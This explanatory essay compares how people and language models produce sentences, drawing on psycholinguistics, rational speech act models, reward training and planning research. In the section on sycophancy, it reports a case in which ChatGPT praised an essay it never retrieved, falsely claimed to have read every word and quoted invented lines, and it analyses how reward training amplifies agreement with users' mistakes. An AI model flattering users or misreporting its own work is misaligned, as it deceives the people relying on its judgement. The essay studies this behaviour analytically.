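# Language-model text generation and human goal-directed speech: how far the analogy holds

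## How a person and a language model each produce a sentence

People mostly talk for a purpose, such as to inform, ask, promise or warn. Linguists and philosophers describe speech in terms of purposes, plans, intentions, meanings and commitments. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to write answers. These answers read so much like human speech that users describe them in the same terms, saying that the assistant meant something or was trying to do something.

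There is disagreement about whether the vocabulary we use for human speech fits language models. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes a range of positions. At one end, critics hold that the apparent meaning of model-generated text is an illusion on the reader's side. At the other, philosophers count ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. The dispute depends partly on how people and models produce a sentence, and the two processes are alike in some ways that one might not expect.

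### How people produce speech

The standard psycholinguistic account of how people produce speech, Levelt's *Speaking* (1989), divides the work among components that each do one job and pass the result along. One component forms the message, the content the speaker wants to convey, before it is put into words. Another finds words for the message, arranges them grammatically and works out their sounds. A third moves the muscles of the chest, throat and mouth. Speakers also listen to both their spoken words and their inner speech, and can stop when they notice trouble.

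Levelt introduced the scheme with a tape of a college admissions interview. An academic asked an applicant of about 18 whether *Othello* was a tragedy of circumstance or of character. After a long silence, the applicant answered that he didn't "know the way ... play well enough sir". A second academic had asked almost the same question some minutes earlier, and Levelt guesses that the applicant spent the silence deciding whether to point this out or to politely admit his ignorance again. He chose to admit it, and to serve that purpose he settled on the thought that he didn't know the play well enough to answer the question. That thought is the message. It had no words yet, but it already had parts (a person, a state of knowledge, a play, a standard) and an emphasis on how well he knew the play.

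A speaker puts a message into words using a mental lexicon of tens of thousands of entries. Each entry holds a word's grammar, which psycholinguists call its lemma, separately from its sound. In *Language Production*, Bock and Levelt (1994) traced the sentence "She was handing him some broccoli" through the steps and matched each step with a slip it can produce. The speaker first chooses lemmas, and a mistake there might put "cauliflower" in the sentence. The speaker then gives them grammatical roles. A mix-up of roles would most likely yield "He was handing her some broccoli", with each pronoun in the right form for its new role, rather than "Him was handing she". Next, the speaker sets the word order and adds endings. One speaker, meaning to say "You ended up ordering some fish dish", said "You ordered up ending some fish dish". The verbs changed places while "-ed" and "-ing" stayed in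 place, which suggests that speakers position endings separately from the words that carry them. The speaker then fills in the sounds.

Speakers do all this at two or three words a second. Most models explain word-finding by spreading activation. Concepts, words and sounds form a network of nodes, and an active node passes some of its activation to the nodes connected with it. A person who sees a picture of a sheep activates the concept of a sheep, which activates the word "sheep", but some activation also leaks to the concept of a goat and from there to the word "goat". In a computer model by the psychologist Ardi Roelofs, the probability of selecting a given word within a short interval is that word's share of the total:

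P(word i) = aᵢ / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of word i, and n is the number of candidate words. "Sheep" nearly always wins, but "goat" has a small chance.

That small chance is one source of slips. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a person who says "tennis bat" for "tennis racket" has the right concept but selects a related word. A person who says "fig beet" for "big feet" has chosen the right words but swapped their first sounds. Levelt also traces the applicant's "way" to the sounds. In his account, "well" and "play" were both ready, and a small timing error blended them.

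The pattern of slips is a large part of the evidence for separate steps. When speakers substitute one word for another, the two belong to the same part of speech 99.7% of the time in one collection that Bock and Levelt cite. In another collection, only 19% of swapped words came from the same phrase, compared with 87% of swapped sounds. Word errors thus tend to follow grammar and can span a sentence, while sound errors usually stay local. This makes sense if speakers arrange words in one step and sounds in another. Collections of overheard slips depend on what the collector notices, so psychologists also provoke slips in the laboratory. In an experiment that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, people silently read pairs such as "dust ball" and "dead bug" and then had to say "barn door" quickly, and some said "darn bore". Outside the laboratory, slips are rare. Levelt (1993)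 cites a count of 86 word-selection errors and 105 other slips in 200,000 words of speech, or about one slip per thousand words.

Levelt held that forming a message and checking one's own speech take attention, and that everything else in speaking is largely automatic, meaning fast, unconscious and hard to interfere with. Speakers produce about fifteen speech sounds a second, which leaves no time to think about each one. Griffin (2024), in *Language Production*, likewise notes that people typically know what idea they are expressing but are unaware of the steps that turn it into movement. Speakers take back control when something goes wrong. One of Levelt's speakers said "a v-, a horizontal line", having apparently caught the word "vertical" after a single sound. The components also overlap. A speaker can be pronouncing "John played" while still finding words for "in Amsterdam", and researchers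 have tried to measure experimentally how far ahead speakers prepare.

Psycholinguists disagree about how strictly the steps follow one another. Dell, Nozari and Oppenheim, in *Word Production*, report an experiment in which people named pictures but on some trials had to read a printed word aloud instead. When the picture showed a couch, they read "soda" faster than an unrelated word if it appeared 150 milliseconds after the picture. The alternative name "sofa" had probably already activated its sounds, although these people nearly always called the picture a couch. Activation can therefore reach the sounds of a word that the speaker does not select. Pickering and Strijkers (2024), in *Language Production and Prediction in a Parallel Activation Model*, go further and argue that a word's meaning, grammar and sound become active together. The staged view remains the common reference point.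 *From structure to sequence*, which fits a computational model to data from people with aphasia, ranks two-stage accounts of sentence building among the most widely accepted in the field.

Psycholinguists can say a good deal about how a purpose becomes a sentence but rather little about where the purpose comes from. Levelt wrote that speakers transform intentions and thoughts into speech in a "still rather mysterious way", and he conceded that his message-forming component was a label for something that needed further explanation. Bock and Levelt set aside the question of how a speaker first arrives at the notions to express.

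### How a language model produces text

A language model starts from text, which software first cuts into tokens. These can be words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation marks (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). The network turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that reflects the contexts in which the token tends to occur. An operation called attention then adjusts each embedding based on related tokens elsewhere in the text. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". Near "tennis" or "serve", its embedding shifts towards sporting vocabulary, so it ends up with different numbers from a "racket" that means a loud noise.

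After many rounds of this arithmetic the network has a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i, given the text so far) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, v is the size of the vocabulary, and exp is the exponential function, which makes every term positive. The formula has the same form as the one in Roelofs's model of word selection, since each gives a candidate its share of a total. But activation in Roelofs's model flows from a concept the speaker wants to express, while a language model's scores come from the preceding text and from connections set during training.

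Software then picks a token. It can take the most probable one every time, or it can sample, which means drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that the same prompt may yield different answers on different occasions. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Take Shanahan's prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A model might give most of the probability to "Neil". With "Neil" in place, "Armstrong" becomes close to certain. If each name is a single token, the probability of the whole continuation is the product of the two steps:

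P(Neil Armstrong, given the prompt) = P(Neil, given the prompt) × P(Armstrong, given the prompt and "Neil")

The loop continues until the chosen token is a special end-of-answer marker or the text reaches a length limit. The ordinary procedure never changes an earlier token, so any correction has to be made in later text. Knowing the procedure is not enough to determine whether the network already represents later words while computing the current token, which has to be tested by experiments on the network's internal states.

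The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast body of text. At each position the network assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The algorithm minimises the average of −log P(actual next token), a quantity that is large when the network confidently predicts the wrong token and close to zero when it confidently predicts the right one.

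The result, a base model, is good at continuing documents, which is different from answering questions. Shanahan points out that the question "What country is to the south of Rwanda?" followed immediately by its answer may not be a very likely piece of text. But plays and film scripts are full of questions and answers, so developers of early question-answering systems put a hidden preface before the user's words. The preface introduced a conversation between a human user and a knowledgeable AI agent and included a few sample questions with their answers. After such a preface, "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a likely continuation of the script.

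Post-training builds this behaviour into the parameters without changing the loop that produces the text. One method is training by example, in which developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Another is training by reward, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score can come from people who compare answers, from a second network trained to predict such preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

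*When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in the online magazine The Argument, compares how a base model and an assistant responded to the prompt "who was the president in 1880 answer in iambic pentameter". The base model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, produced a continuation that read as if the prompt came from the middle of a document. It closed a parenthesis that had never been opened, discussed how long the question had taken to answer, and then moved on to the letters of a Mrs. Taylor. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, produced a poem that began "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes".

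The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude. The column acknowledges that GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, so size probably explains much of the Taylor story's incoherence. Size does not explain the change of task. A larger base model would probably write a more convincing document around the same words, and it might well write the poem if the surrounding text made a poem likely, as the invisible preface does in Shanahan's example. After post-training, the poem is the probable continuation even without such a preface.

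Many current models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. In an early version of this, the prompt simply asked for it, and Shanahan mentions the discovery that models did better on reasoning tasks when told to "think step by step". Developers now train models to do it without being asked, often with rewards for correct final answers. The model produces the reasoning tokens in the same loop and adds each one to the text, so the probabilities for the answer depend on both the question and the reasoning. Users may see only a summary of that reasoning. This part of the process looks most like a speaker working out what to say, although the reasoning is already in words, while a message in Levelt's account is not.

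### The analogy and where it could fail

The strongest simple form of the analogy is that a person speaking and a language model answering both put words together to serve a goal. The person's goal is to communicate something. The model's text serves the goal that post-training rewarded and that the user's instruction makes specific, such as answering a question about 1880 correctly and in verse.

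On the staged account of speech, people do not deliberately choose most of their words. They attend to what they want to say, and an automatic process finds the words, usually correctly but sometimes with errors such as "tennis bat". This supports the analogy with language models. Stone and Stojnić remark that anyone familiar with these models will recognise the description of word selection, in which information spreads through a persistent network. Any deep difference between people and models probably lies outside word selection, and there are six obvious places to look.

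- The source of the goal. A speaker's purposes grow out of needs, beliefs and obligations. Whatever goals a model's text serves come from training and from the prompt, and it is not obvious that these are the model's own.
- The plan. Speakers have a message before they have the words for it. Engineers gave language models no component with that job, though training may have produced something that does similar work.
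- The intention. The philosopher Paul Grice defined a communicative intention as the intention to produce an effect in an audience by getting it to recognise that very intention. A goal can shape a text without anything so elaborate behind it.
- The speaker. When the applicant said "I", he meant himself. An assistant's "I" might refer to the network, to the character whose way of talking the network reproduces, or to nothing at all.
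- The meaning. "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has a meaning in English whoever or whatever produces it. Whether a model means anything by the sentence is a further question.
- The relation to a listener. In one of Shanahan's examples a man named Bob answers a question from Alice, whom he has known for years. He is aware that a person will hear him, and he has some idea of what she already knows and what his answer will lead her to believe. A model has the text of the conversation to go on, and perhaps some stored notes about the user.

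## Predicting words and choosing words for their effect

People who argue over whether a language model has goals often have different things in mind. Suppose a user asks an assistant which country lies south of Rwanda, and the assistant answers "Burundi". The word "goal" might then refer to any of these:

- The training objective: the quantity that an algorithm improved as it adjusted the network's parameters. In pretraining this was the probability of the actual next token, and in reward training it was the reward.
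- The computation: whatever the finished network does with the question to arrive at "Burundi".
- The use: what the answer is for. In this case the user wants to know a fact about Africa.

The training objective explains how the network got its parameters, but training has normally finished by the time a user types a question. The purpose the output serves can be entirely the user's, as it is with a dictionary. When a person answers the question, the wish to tell someone a fact helps produce the words. The analogy with speech therefore depends mostly on whether anything in the network's computation plays the same role as that wish.

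### Does training on prediction rule out a purpose?

In 2022 Shanahan argued that a person who prompts a language model is only ever asking how a text might go on. On this view, someone who types his prompt about the first person on the Moon is asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public English text, rather than asking about history. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to the question about words. The same goes for "Twinkle twinkle", which a model will probably continue with "little star", and for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. The model handles all three prompts with the same operation, though they differ a great deal to a reader, since Armstrong's walk is a fact about the Moon, Frodo's return to the Shire is a fact about a novel, and the little star is barely a fact at all.

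Shanahan concluded that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Someone can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" in the nursery rhyme, but it makes no sense to say they know that twinkle twinkle little.

He thought post-training changed this only slightly. If half the public revered a politician called Boris Frump and half reviled him, a base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with praise or with an insult. If developers then trained it on ratings from people told to favour neutral answers, the likely continuation would become "well-known politician". The model would then be predicting which words, of those that raters would approve of, are likely to come next.

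Shanahan anticipated the reply that a network might develop something like knowledge because this improves prediction. He allowed that training could produce remarkable mechanisms, but held that they cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because a bare model has no access to anything outside the text. His argument depends at least as much on the model's lack of contact with the world as on its training to predict.

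Many readers nevertheless took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He wrote that he was concerned with when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief", and he thought it became more appropriate as developers added sight, tools and a body. In his example, a person who wonders whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look, then change what they say, but a simple text-only chatbot cannot.

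The Argument's 2026 column responded to other defenders of the "just a predictor" view. Besides comparing GPT-2 with Claude, it pointed out that a user can ask an assistant for grammatical English that is as surprising as possible, and get it. This suggests that the system can also use its ability to predict words to choose unlikely ones. One commenter replied that post-training only shifts the predictions of a base model, which already holds nearly all the information.

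The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that this objection confuses levels, and that people are predictors on the same levels as language models.

| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution favours survival and reproduction | Companies seek profit |
| Learning method | The brain predicts its next sensation | The network predicts the next token |
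| What learning builds | A model of the world, and ordinary reasoning | Probably a model of the world too |
| Mechanism | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of numbers in the network |

Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for reproduction, but people don't think about reproduction when they add three and three, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to take a vow of celibacy. Alexander says the same is true of learning within a lifetime. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but an adult doing sums is just adding numbers.

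His example from a language model is a literal case of next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the number of characters already in the line as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves. Training rewarded correct guesses about the line break, and the network learned to make them by something like counting and comparing.

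This is a good reply to anyone who infers what a model computes from its training objective. The comparison with evolution is enough to establish it, regardless of how brains learn.

The further claim, that people are predictors too, needs more support. Alexander relies on predictive coding, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when the input differs. He backs it with a definition from Wikipedia and a remark that neuroscientists increasingly treat it as a key principle, and he calls the parallel with token prediction very close but not exact. But his symmetry depends on prediction being the brain's main way of learning, which is a stronger claim than the fairly modest one that the brain makes predictions. Mathematical work in the same tradition does not settle this. *Decision, Inference, and Information*, for instance, proves that in active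 inference, a related theory of how agents act, choosing an action amounts to weighing how it is likely to turn out against how far it departs from habit. This result concerns the theory's equations, which may or may not describe brains.

Even if the stronger claim is true, a shared learning method would not imply a shared purpose. By Alexander's own reasoning, a training objective does not determine what a mind is trying to do, so two minds with similar objectives can be trying to do quite different things. A baby has needs such as food, and its sensations depend partly on what it does, whereas a network in pretraining predicts text that people have already written and that its output cannot change. A base model also produces words by sampling from its own predictions, while a person can expect a colleague to say "good morning" without saying it. Alexander accepts that some differences between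 the algorithms may matter. His argument removes a bad reason for denying that models have purposes, but any reason for thinking they do would have to come from evidence about the networks themselves.

### Inferring the writer behind the text

Some of that evidence comes from the nature of pretraining text. People wrote nearly all of it, usually for a reason. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a network that predicts such text well must infer something about the writer. For example, a document might begin "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, so to continue plausibly the network has to represent, in some form, what else a person who does believe it would believe, rather than rely on common opinion.

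Andreas claimed that language models, while predicting text, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. Andreas also claimed that these representations then influence the model's text in the way that a writer's intentions influence what they write.

He illustrated both with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling them by author. When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an O author, close to the mix in the training data. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth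 token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A statements 89% of the time.

Experiments with real text give similar results in narrow cases. Andreas describes one in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92% accuracy. Holding that unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. In another experiment, Li and colleagues changed a network's representation of a beaker from "full" to "empty", and the network then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

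These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, because changing the internal state changed the text. A third case is weaker evidence because it changed only the prompt. Lin and colleagues collected questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, models answered about 38% of them truthfully. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The models evidently had some of the right answers available and gave them more often when the text seemed to come from someone who cared about the truth. They could have done so without representing a desire for truth as such.

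Andreas cautioned that the encyclopedia network as a whole has no communicative intention, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next. Any beliefs and goals it represents belong to the author it is imitating at that point, which is close to the idea that a model plays a role. This author takes shape as the text grows. A human writer begins with an intention, but a network may settle on one kind of author because an early random draw favoured it.

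The models of 2022 also easily lost track of what a text had already said. When a writer's sentence said they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, GPT-3 added that she had always made it for them as a child. Models have since become much better at pursuing a single goal. When The Argument's columnist told Claude that a video game had crashed, Claude found the latest screenshot, read the error message, worked out the cause and fixed the code. Something in the network must keep track of the task, and it must be more general than a unit for favourable reviews. But fixing a game is a different aim from getting someone to understand something.

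### A speaker who wants to be understood

Cognitive scientists have a formula for it. The rational speech act model, which Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), review, treats a speaker as someone who picks words according to what a listener will conclude from them. In its simplest form the probability of choosing an utterance is:

P(u | m) ∝ exp(α × (log L(m | u) − cost(u)))

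The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the message the speaker wants to convey.
- u is an utterance the speaker could use.
- L(m | u) is the probability that a literal-minded listener, who takes words at face value, would arrive at m after hearing u.
- cost(u) is the effort of producing u.
- α is a number, zero or above, that sets how strongly the speaker favours the better options. At zero the speaker picks at random.
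- ∝ means "in proportion to". To get probabilities, one divides each result by the total for all the available utterances.

Suppose a speaker and a listener are looking at two faces. One has glasses only, and the other has glasses and a hat. The speaker's friend is the one with both, and the speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat". "Hat" fits a single face, so the listener is sure to find the friend and L is 1. "Glasses" fits both faces, so L is 1/2. With α at 1 and no costs, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves scores of 1 and 1/2. Dividing by their total of 1.5 gives:

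P("hat") = 1 / 1.5 = 2/3

P("glasses") = 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3

Goodman and Frank include a third face with neither item, which does not change these numbers. A more determined speaker, with α at 4, would say "hat" about 94% of the time. If "hat" were harder to say, with a penalty of log 2, the two utterances would be equally likely.

A listener can use the speaker's choice of word to infer which face is the friend's. A speaker whose friend has only glasses must say "glasses", since "hat" would be false. A speaker whose friend has both says "glasses" a third of the time. If the faces were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "glasses" refers to the face with only glasses is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4. The word "glasses" therefore suggests "and no hat" to the listener, although this isn't part of its dictionary meaning.

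Experiments with simple games of this kind support the model. In one, people looked at sets of geometric shapes and divided $100 in bets among the things a speaker might say or mean. The model's predictions correlated strongly with the average bets. It is less certain that people speak this way outside such games. Goodman and Frank note that most research concerns how listeners expect speakers to behave. Real speakers are often egocentric and hurried, and often say more than they need to, as in "glasses and no hat".

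Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, tested one part of the formula on ordinary conversation. They asked which alternatives a speaker is choosing among. In "My boss confirmed that we were absolutely crazy", for example, the speaker could have followed "confirmed" with "we were wildly off the mark", which conveys much the same thing, or with "that the meeting has been rescheduled", which is good English but conveys something else. They call continuations of the first kind goal-directed, because they keep the speaker's communicative goal fixed. They call a set of alternatives goal-agnostic if it includes anything that fits the context.

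The researchers took statements and questions of 10 to 30 words from the Switchboard collection of recorded conversations and cut each one after its main verb. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote both kinds of continuation, and a judge model removed the goal-directed ones that were not true paraphrases. A manual check of 400 of the judge's decisions found 98.75% correct. After this filtering, 309 contexts with 12,360 generated continuations remained. The researchers kept 6,335 of these continuations so that the generated and human ones matched in length and in how evenly they spread information.

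For each continuation, they calculated several costs. The most important is surprisal, −log p(continuation | context), which is high when a language model assigns the words a low probability. They calculated it with GPT-2. They then counted how often the words the person actually said had the lowest cost in the set.

| Measure of cost | Lowest among goal-directed alternatives | Lowest among goal-agnostic alternatives |
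|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| Uneven information from word to word | 34.1% | 16.2% |
| Uneven information across the whole utterance | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Length in words | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Expected by chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |

Chance levels differ because the sets differ in size, but relative to chance, surprisal did 3.24 times better among goal-directed alternatives and 2.11 times better among goal-agnostic ones. In a second analysis, of paired continuations, the effect of surprisal was about seven times as strong when the goal was fixed. It seems that once people know what they want to say, they tend to say it in the most predictable way.

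The results call for some caution because the paraphrases had to differ from the original sentence and from one another, which may have pushed GPT-4o towards less natural wording. The generated continuations were no more surprising than the human ones overall, but the paraphrases alone could still have been. The data also cover only English and a single kind of choice point.

The study shows that even a next-token predictor as weak as GPT-2 is a good guide to how people word a given message, which fits the largely automatic word-finding that Levelt described. But the predictor did this well only after the researchers supplied the message through paraphrases. They also assumed that listeners would understand all the alternatives equally well, so the results concern cost(u) and do not test log L(m | u), the term in which the speaker takes account of the listener.

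### A reply that earns a high score

Reward training has a formula of its own. Developers want replies with high rewards, but they also want to keep the fluency and knowledge of the original model. A common method therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from it. The algorithm looks for the distribution p over replies that maximises:

average reward under p − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

In this expression p₀ is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under p of log(p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)). It is zero when p and p₀ are identical and grows as they move apart. The best possible p is:

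P(y | x) ∝ p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where x is the prompt, y is a reply and r(x, y) is the reward for giving that reply to that prompt. To see why this is the optimum, call this distribution p\* and let Z be the total one divides by to make its probabilities add up to one. A little algebra turns the quantity to maximise into β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p\*). Only the last part depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals p\*.

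Suppose a user has made a mistake, and the original model might give any of three replies. The rewards are invented, and β is 1.

| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Original probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt and correct | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.43 |
| Agrees with the mistake | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.47 |
| Ramble | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The agreeing reply more than doubles its share and overtakes the correct one. Halving β to 0.5 would raise that share to 0.73. With no penalty, the model would eventually give only the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They suggest reading the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the original model is the prior belief about how to reply and the reward is the evidence. Real training only approximates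 the optimum, because rewards come from limited data and networks have limited capacity.

The speaker's formula contains a message, m, for the listener to recover. The best word depends on the message, so a speaker whose friend has no hat will never say "hat". The reward formula contains a prompt, a reply and a score, but no symbol for what the reply is meant to convey. This is one reason to doubt that reward training commits a model to a message.

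Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, makes the best case against drawing the contrast so sharply. Suppose that a speaker's cost is surprisal, −log p₀(u), and that α is 1. The speaker's formula then simplifies to:

P(u | m) ∝ p₀(u) × L(m | u)

The reward formula has the same form, with exp(r / β) in place of the listener. In Nguyen's proposed reading, the original model supplies fluent candidate replies and the reward predicts how a listener would judge them. The resemblance is more than algebraic, since researchers have also applied the general pattern, a habit adjusted by a goal, to people. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* models how people find words using the rate-distortion theory of control, in which departing from well-practised routines takes effort.

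But Nguyen also explains why the reward is a poor substitute for a listener. A listener's interpretations can be set out in a table with a row for every intention a speaker might have and a column for every utterance. A real listener has the whole table and can say what they would infer from any utterance. A reward function has only one row. When the task is to summarise an article, that row is always something like "give a good summary". A reward of 6 out of 10 shows that the summary fell short, but not whether it was too long or unfaithful to the article.

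Without a table of listener probabilities, messages also don't compete with each other. A listener's probabilities for the possible messages behind an utterance must add up to one, so words that make one message very likely make the others less likely, which is why "hat" is informative. Rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a vague, pleasant reply can score well on every prompt.

*CRAFT* (2026) builds on Nguyen's framework to study several models that must cooperate when each has only part of the information. It repeats Nguyen's result that any language model counts as a "pragmatic speaker" if the same model also serves as the imagined listener, which shows how little the label requires.

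A trained network may still have a message to convey, because the reward formula describes the target of training and leaves open how the network computes its output. Nguyen notes that models may learn to reason about listeners by imitating the many texts in which people do so. If Andreas is right, the original model p₀ already contains partial representations of what writers want to convey, and reward training may use them. The formula shows only that reward training does not require these representations.

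### Why reward can favour agreement

Language models tend to affirm what a user believes or hopes even when it is wrong, which is called sycophancy. Stone and Stojnić discuss a case from 2025 in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she gave it a link to one, it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. When she later asked whether it was really reading her work, it said it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had not written.

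Both formulas help explain what is wrong with the praise. In the speaker's formula, "stunning" tells the listener something about an essay only if the speaker would have used a different word for a worse one. In the reward formula, the praise becomes more likely if similar replies have scored well, even if it tells the listener nothing about the essay.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when reward training makes the problem worse. Divide the possible replies into those that agree with the user's mistake and those that do not. For each group, take the average of exp(r / β), weighted by how likely the original model was to give each reply. Agreement becomes more common exactly when its average is the higher one. In the three-reply example, that average is 7.39 for the agreeing reply and 2.07 for the other two together. The change in the probability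 of agreeing is:

0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 2.07) / 3.14 = 0.27

which is the rise from 0.20 to 0.47. The first two numbers are the original probabilities of agreeing and not agreeing, and 3.14 is the total Z. If the original model was almost certain not to agree, their product is close to zero and the same rewards do little harm. A model that already answers firmly is therefore hard to push towards flattery.

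The skew in the rewards comes from the people who compare replies. A rater may prefer an answer that feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. A small majority preference for agreement does not always skew the reward. In the standard method of learning rewards from comparisons, the skew depends on the average log-odds of preferring the agreeing reply, so a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly reject agreement can outweigh many in which they mildly favour it.

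To measure how common the skew is, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Companies' private reward models may be better or worse than the public ones.

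Shapira and colleagues also calculated the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts β × log(7.39 / 2.07), or about 1.27, from the reward of the agreeing reply. The probability of that reply then stays at 0.20, and the probability of the correct reply rises to 0.66. In practice, agreement is hard to detect reliably, since a reply can endorse a mistake by omission.

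Human speakers also say pleasant things that they do not quite believe. Goodman and Frank mention versions of the speaker's formula that include a value for kindness as well as for informing. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) takes a model of this kind, originally about how people give feedback in delicate situations, and applies it to language models. According to the Kempner Institute's *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, the balance of values shifted most early in training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. If that holds generally, raters' preferences only partly explain a model's politeness, and some of it comes from the people whose text the model learned to predict. A polite person weighs the listener's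 feelings against the truth, but these studies infer values from what models write, and a model could produce the same pattern without weighing either.

When the reward comes from an automatic check, raters' tastes don't affect it. Suppose a checker gives the correct reply in the example a reward of 1 and the others 0. With β at 1, the correct reply rises from 0.5 to 0.73 and the agreeing reply falls from 0.2 to 0.11. Shapira and colleagues observe that if such a reward still favours wrong answers, the check is badly specified. No automatic check exists for a question like which of Guinzburg's essays would impress an agent.

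Rewarding a model for answers that pass an automatic check makes its text more reliable, but it does not make the training more like learning to communicate. A proof checker gives full reward to a correct proof even if no reader can follow it, while a human rater reads the reply and may mark it down for being confusing.

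## Planning what to say before saying it

A language model that has written half a sentence may already represent the other half in some form. Its training objective and token-by-token procedure neither establish this nor rule it out. Psychologists have studied the same question in people for decades, mostly by timing how long speakers wait before they start. With language models, researchers can also change the network's internal activity and see how the text changes.

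### How far ahead people plan

In *How Incremental Is Language Production?*, Ferreira and Swets (2002) had students add pairs of two-digit numbers and say the result aloud. One group said only the sum, another put it at the start of a sentence ("Forty-seven is the answer"), and another put it at the end ("The answer is forty-seven"). On problems without carrying, each group waited about 2.3 seconds before speaking, and harder sums lengthened the wait equally in all three. So the students who put the sum at the end did not start early and calculate while saying "the answer is", even though those words never changed and took about half a second to say.

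The researchers then put other students under time pressure. A bar on the screen shrank over two to four seconds and set off a loud beep if it ran out. Everyone now said "The answer is" followed by the sum. For the same problems, the wait before speaking fell to 0.63 seconds, and 96% of the answers were still correct. These students stretched out "the answer is" when the sum was hard, so they were evidently calculating while they talked. But they also started slightly later when the ones column was hard (647 milliseconds, against 621 when it was easy). The ones come at the end of the sentence, so they had done some work on the last word before they started speaking.

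The hurried students were also faster overall, taking about a second less than the unhurried ones from seeing the problem to finishing the sentence. Ferreira and Swets concluded that people can plan while they speak but prefer to prepare more than they have to, and that they can control how much they prepare.

A sum is part of the message, though, and a speaker could have the message ready without having the words. Ferreira and Swets describe an experiment by Meyer (1996) on the words themselves, in which Dutch speakers produced simple sentences while hearing a distracting word. They started later if the distractor was related in meaning to either noun in the sentence, but a distractor that sounded like a noun interfered only if it sounded like the first one. The speakers had apparently chosen both nouns before they began but had prepared the sound of only the first.

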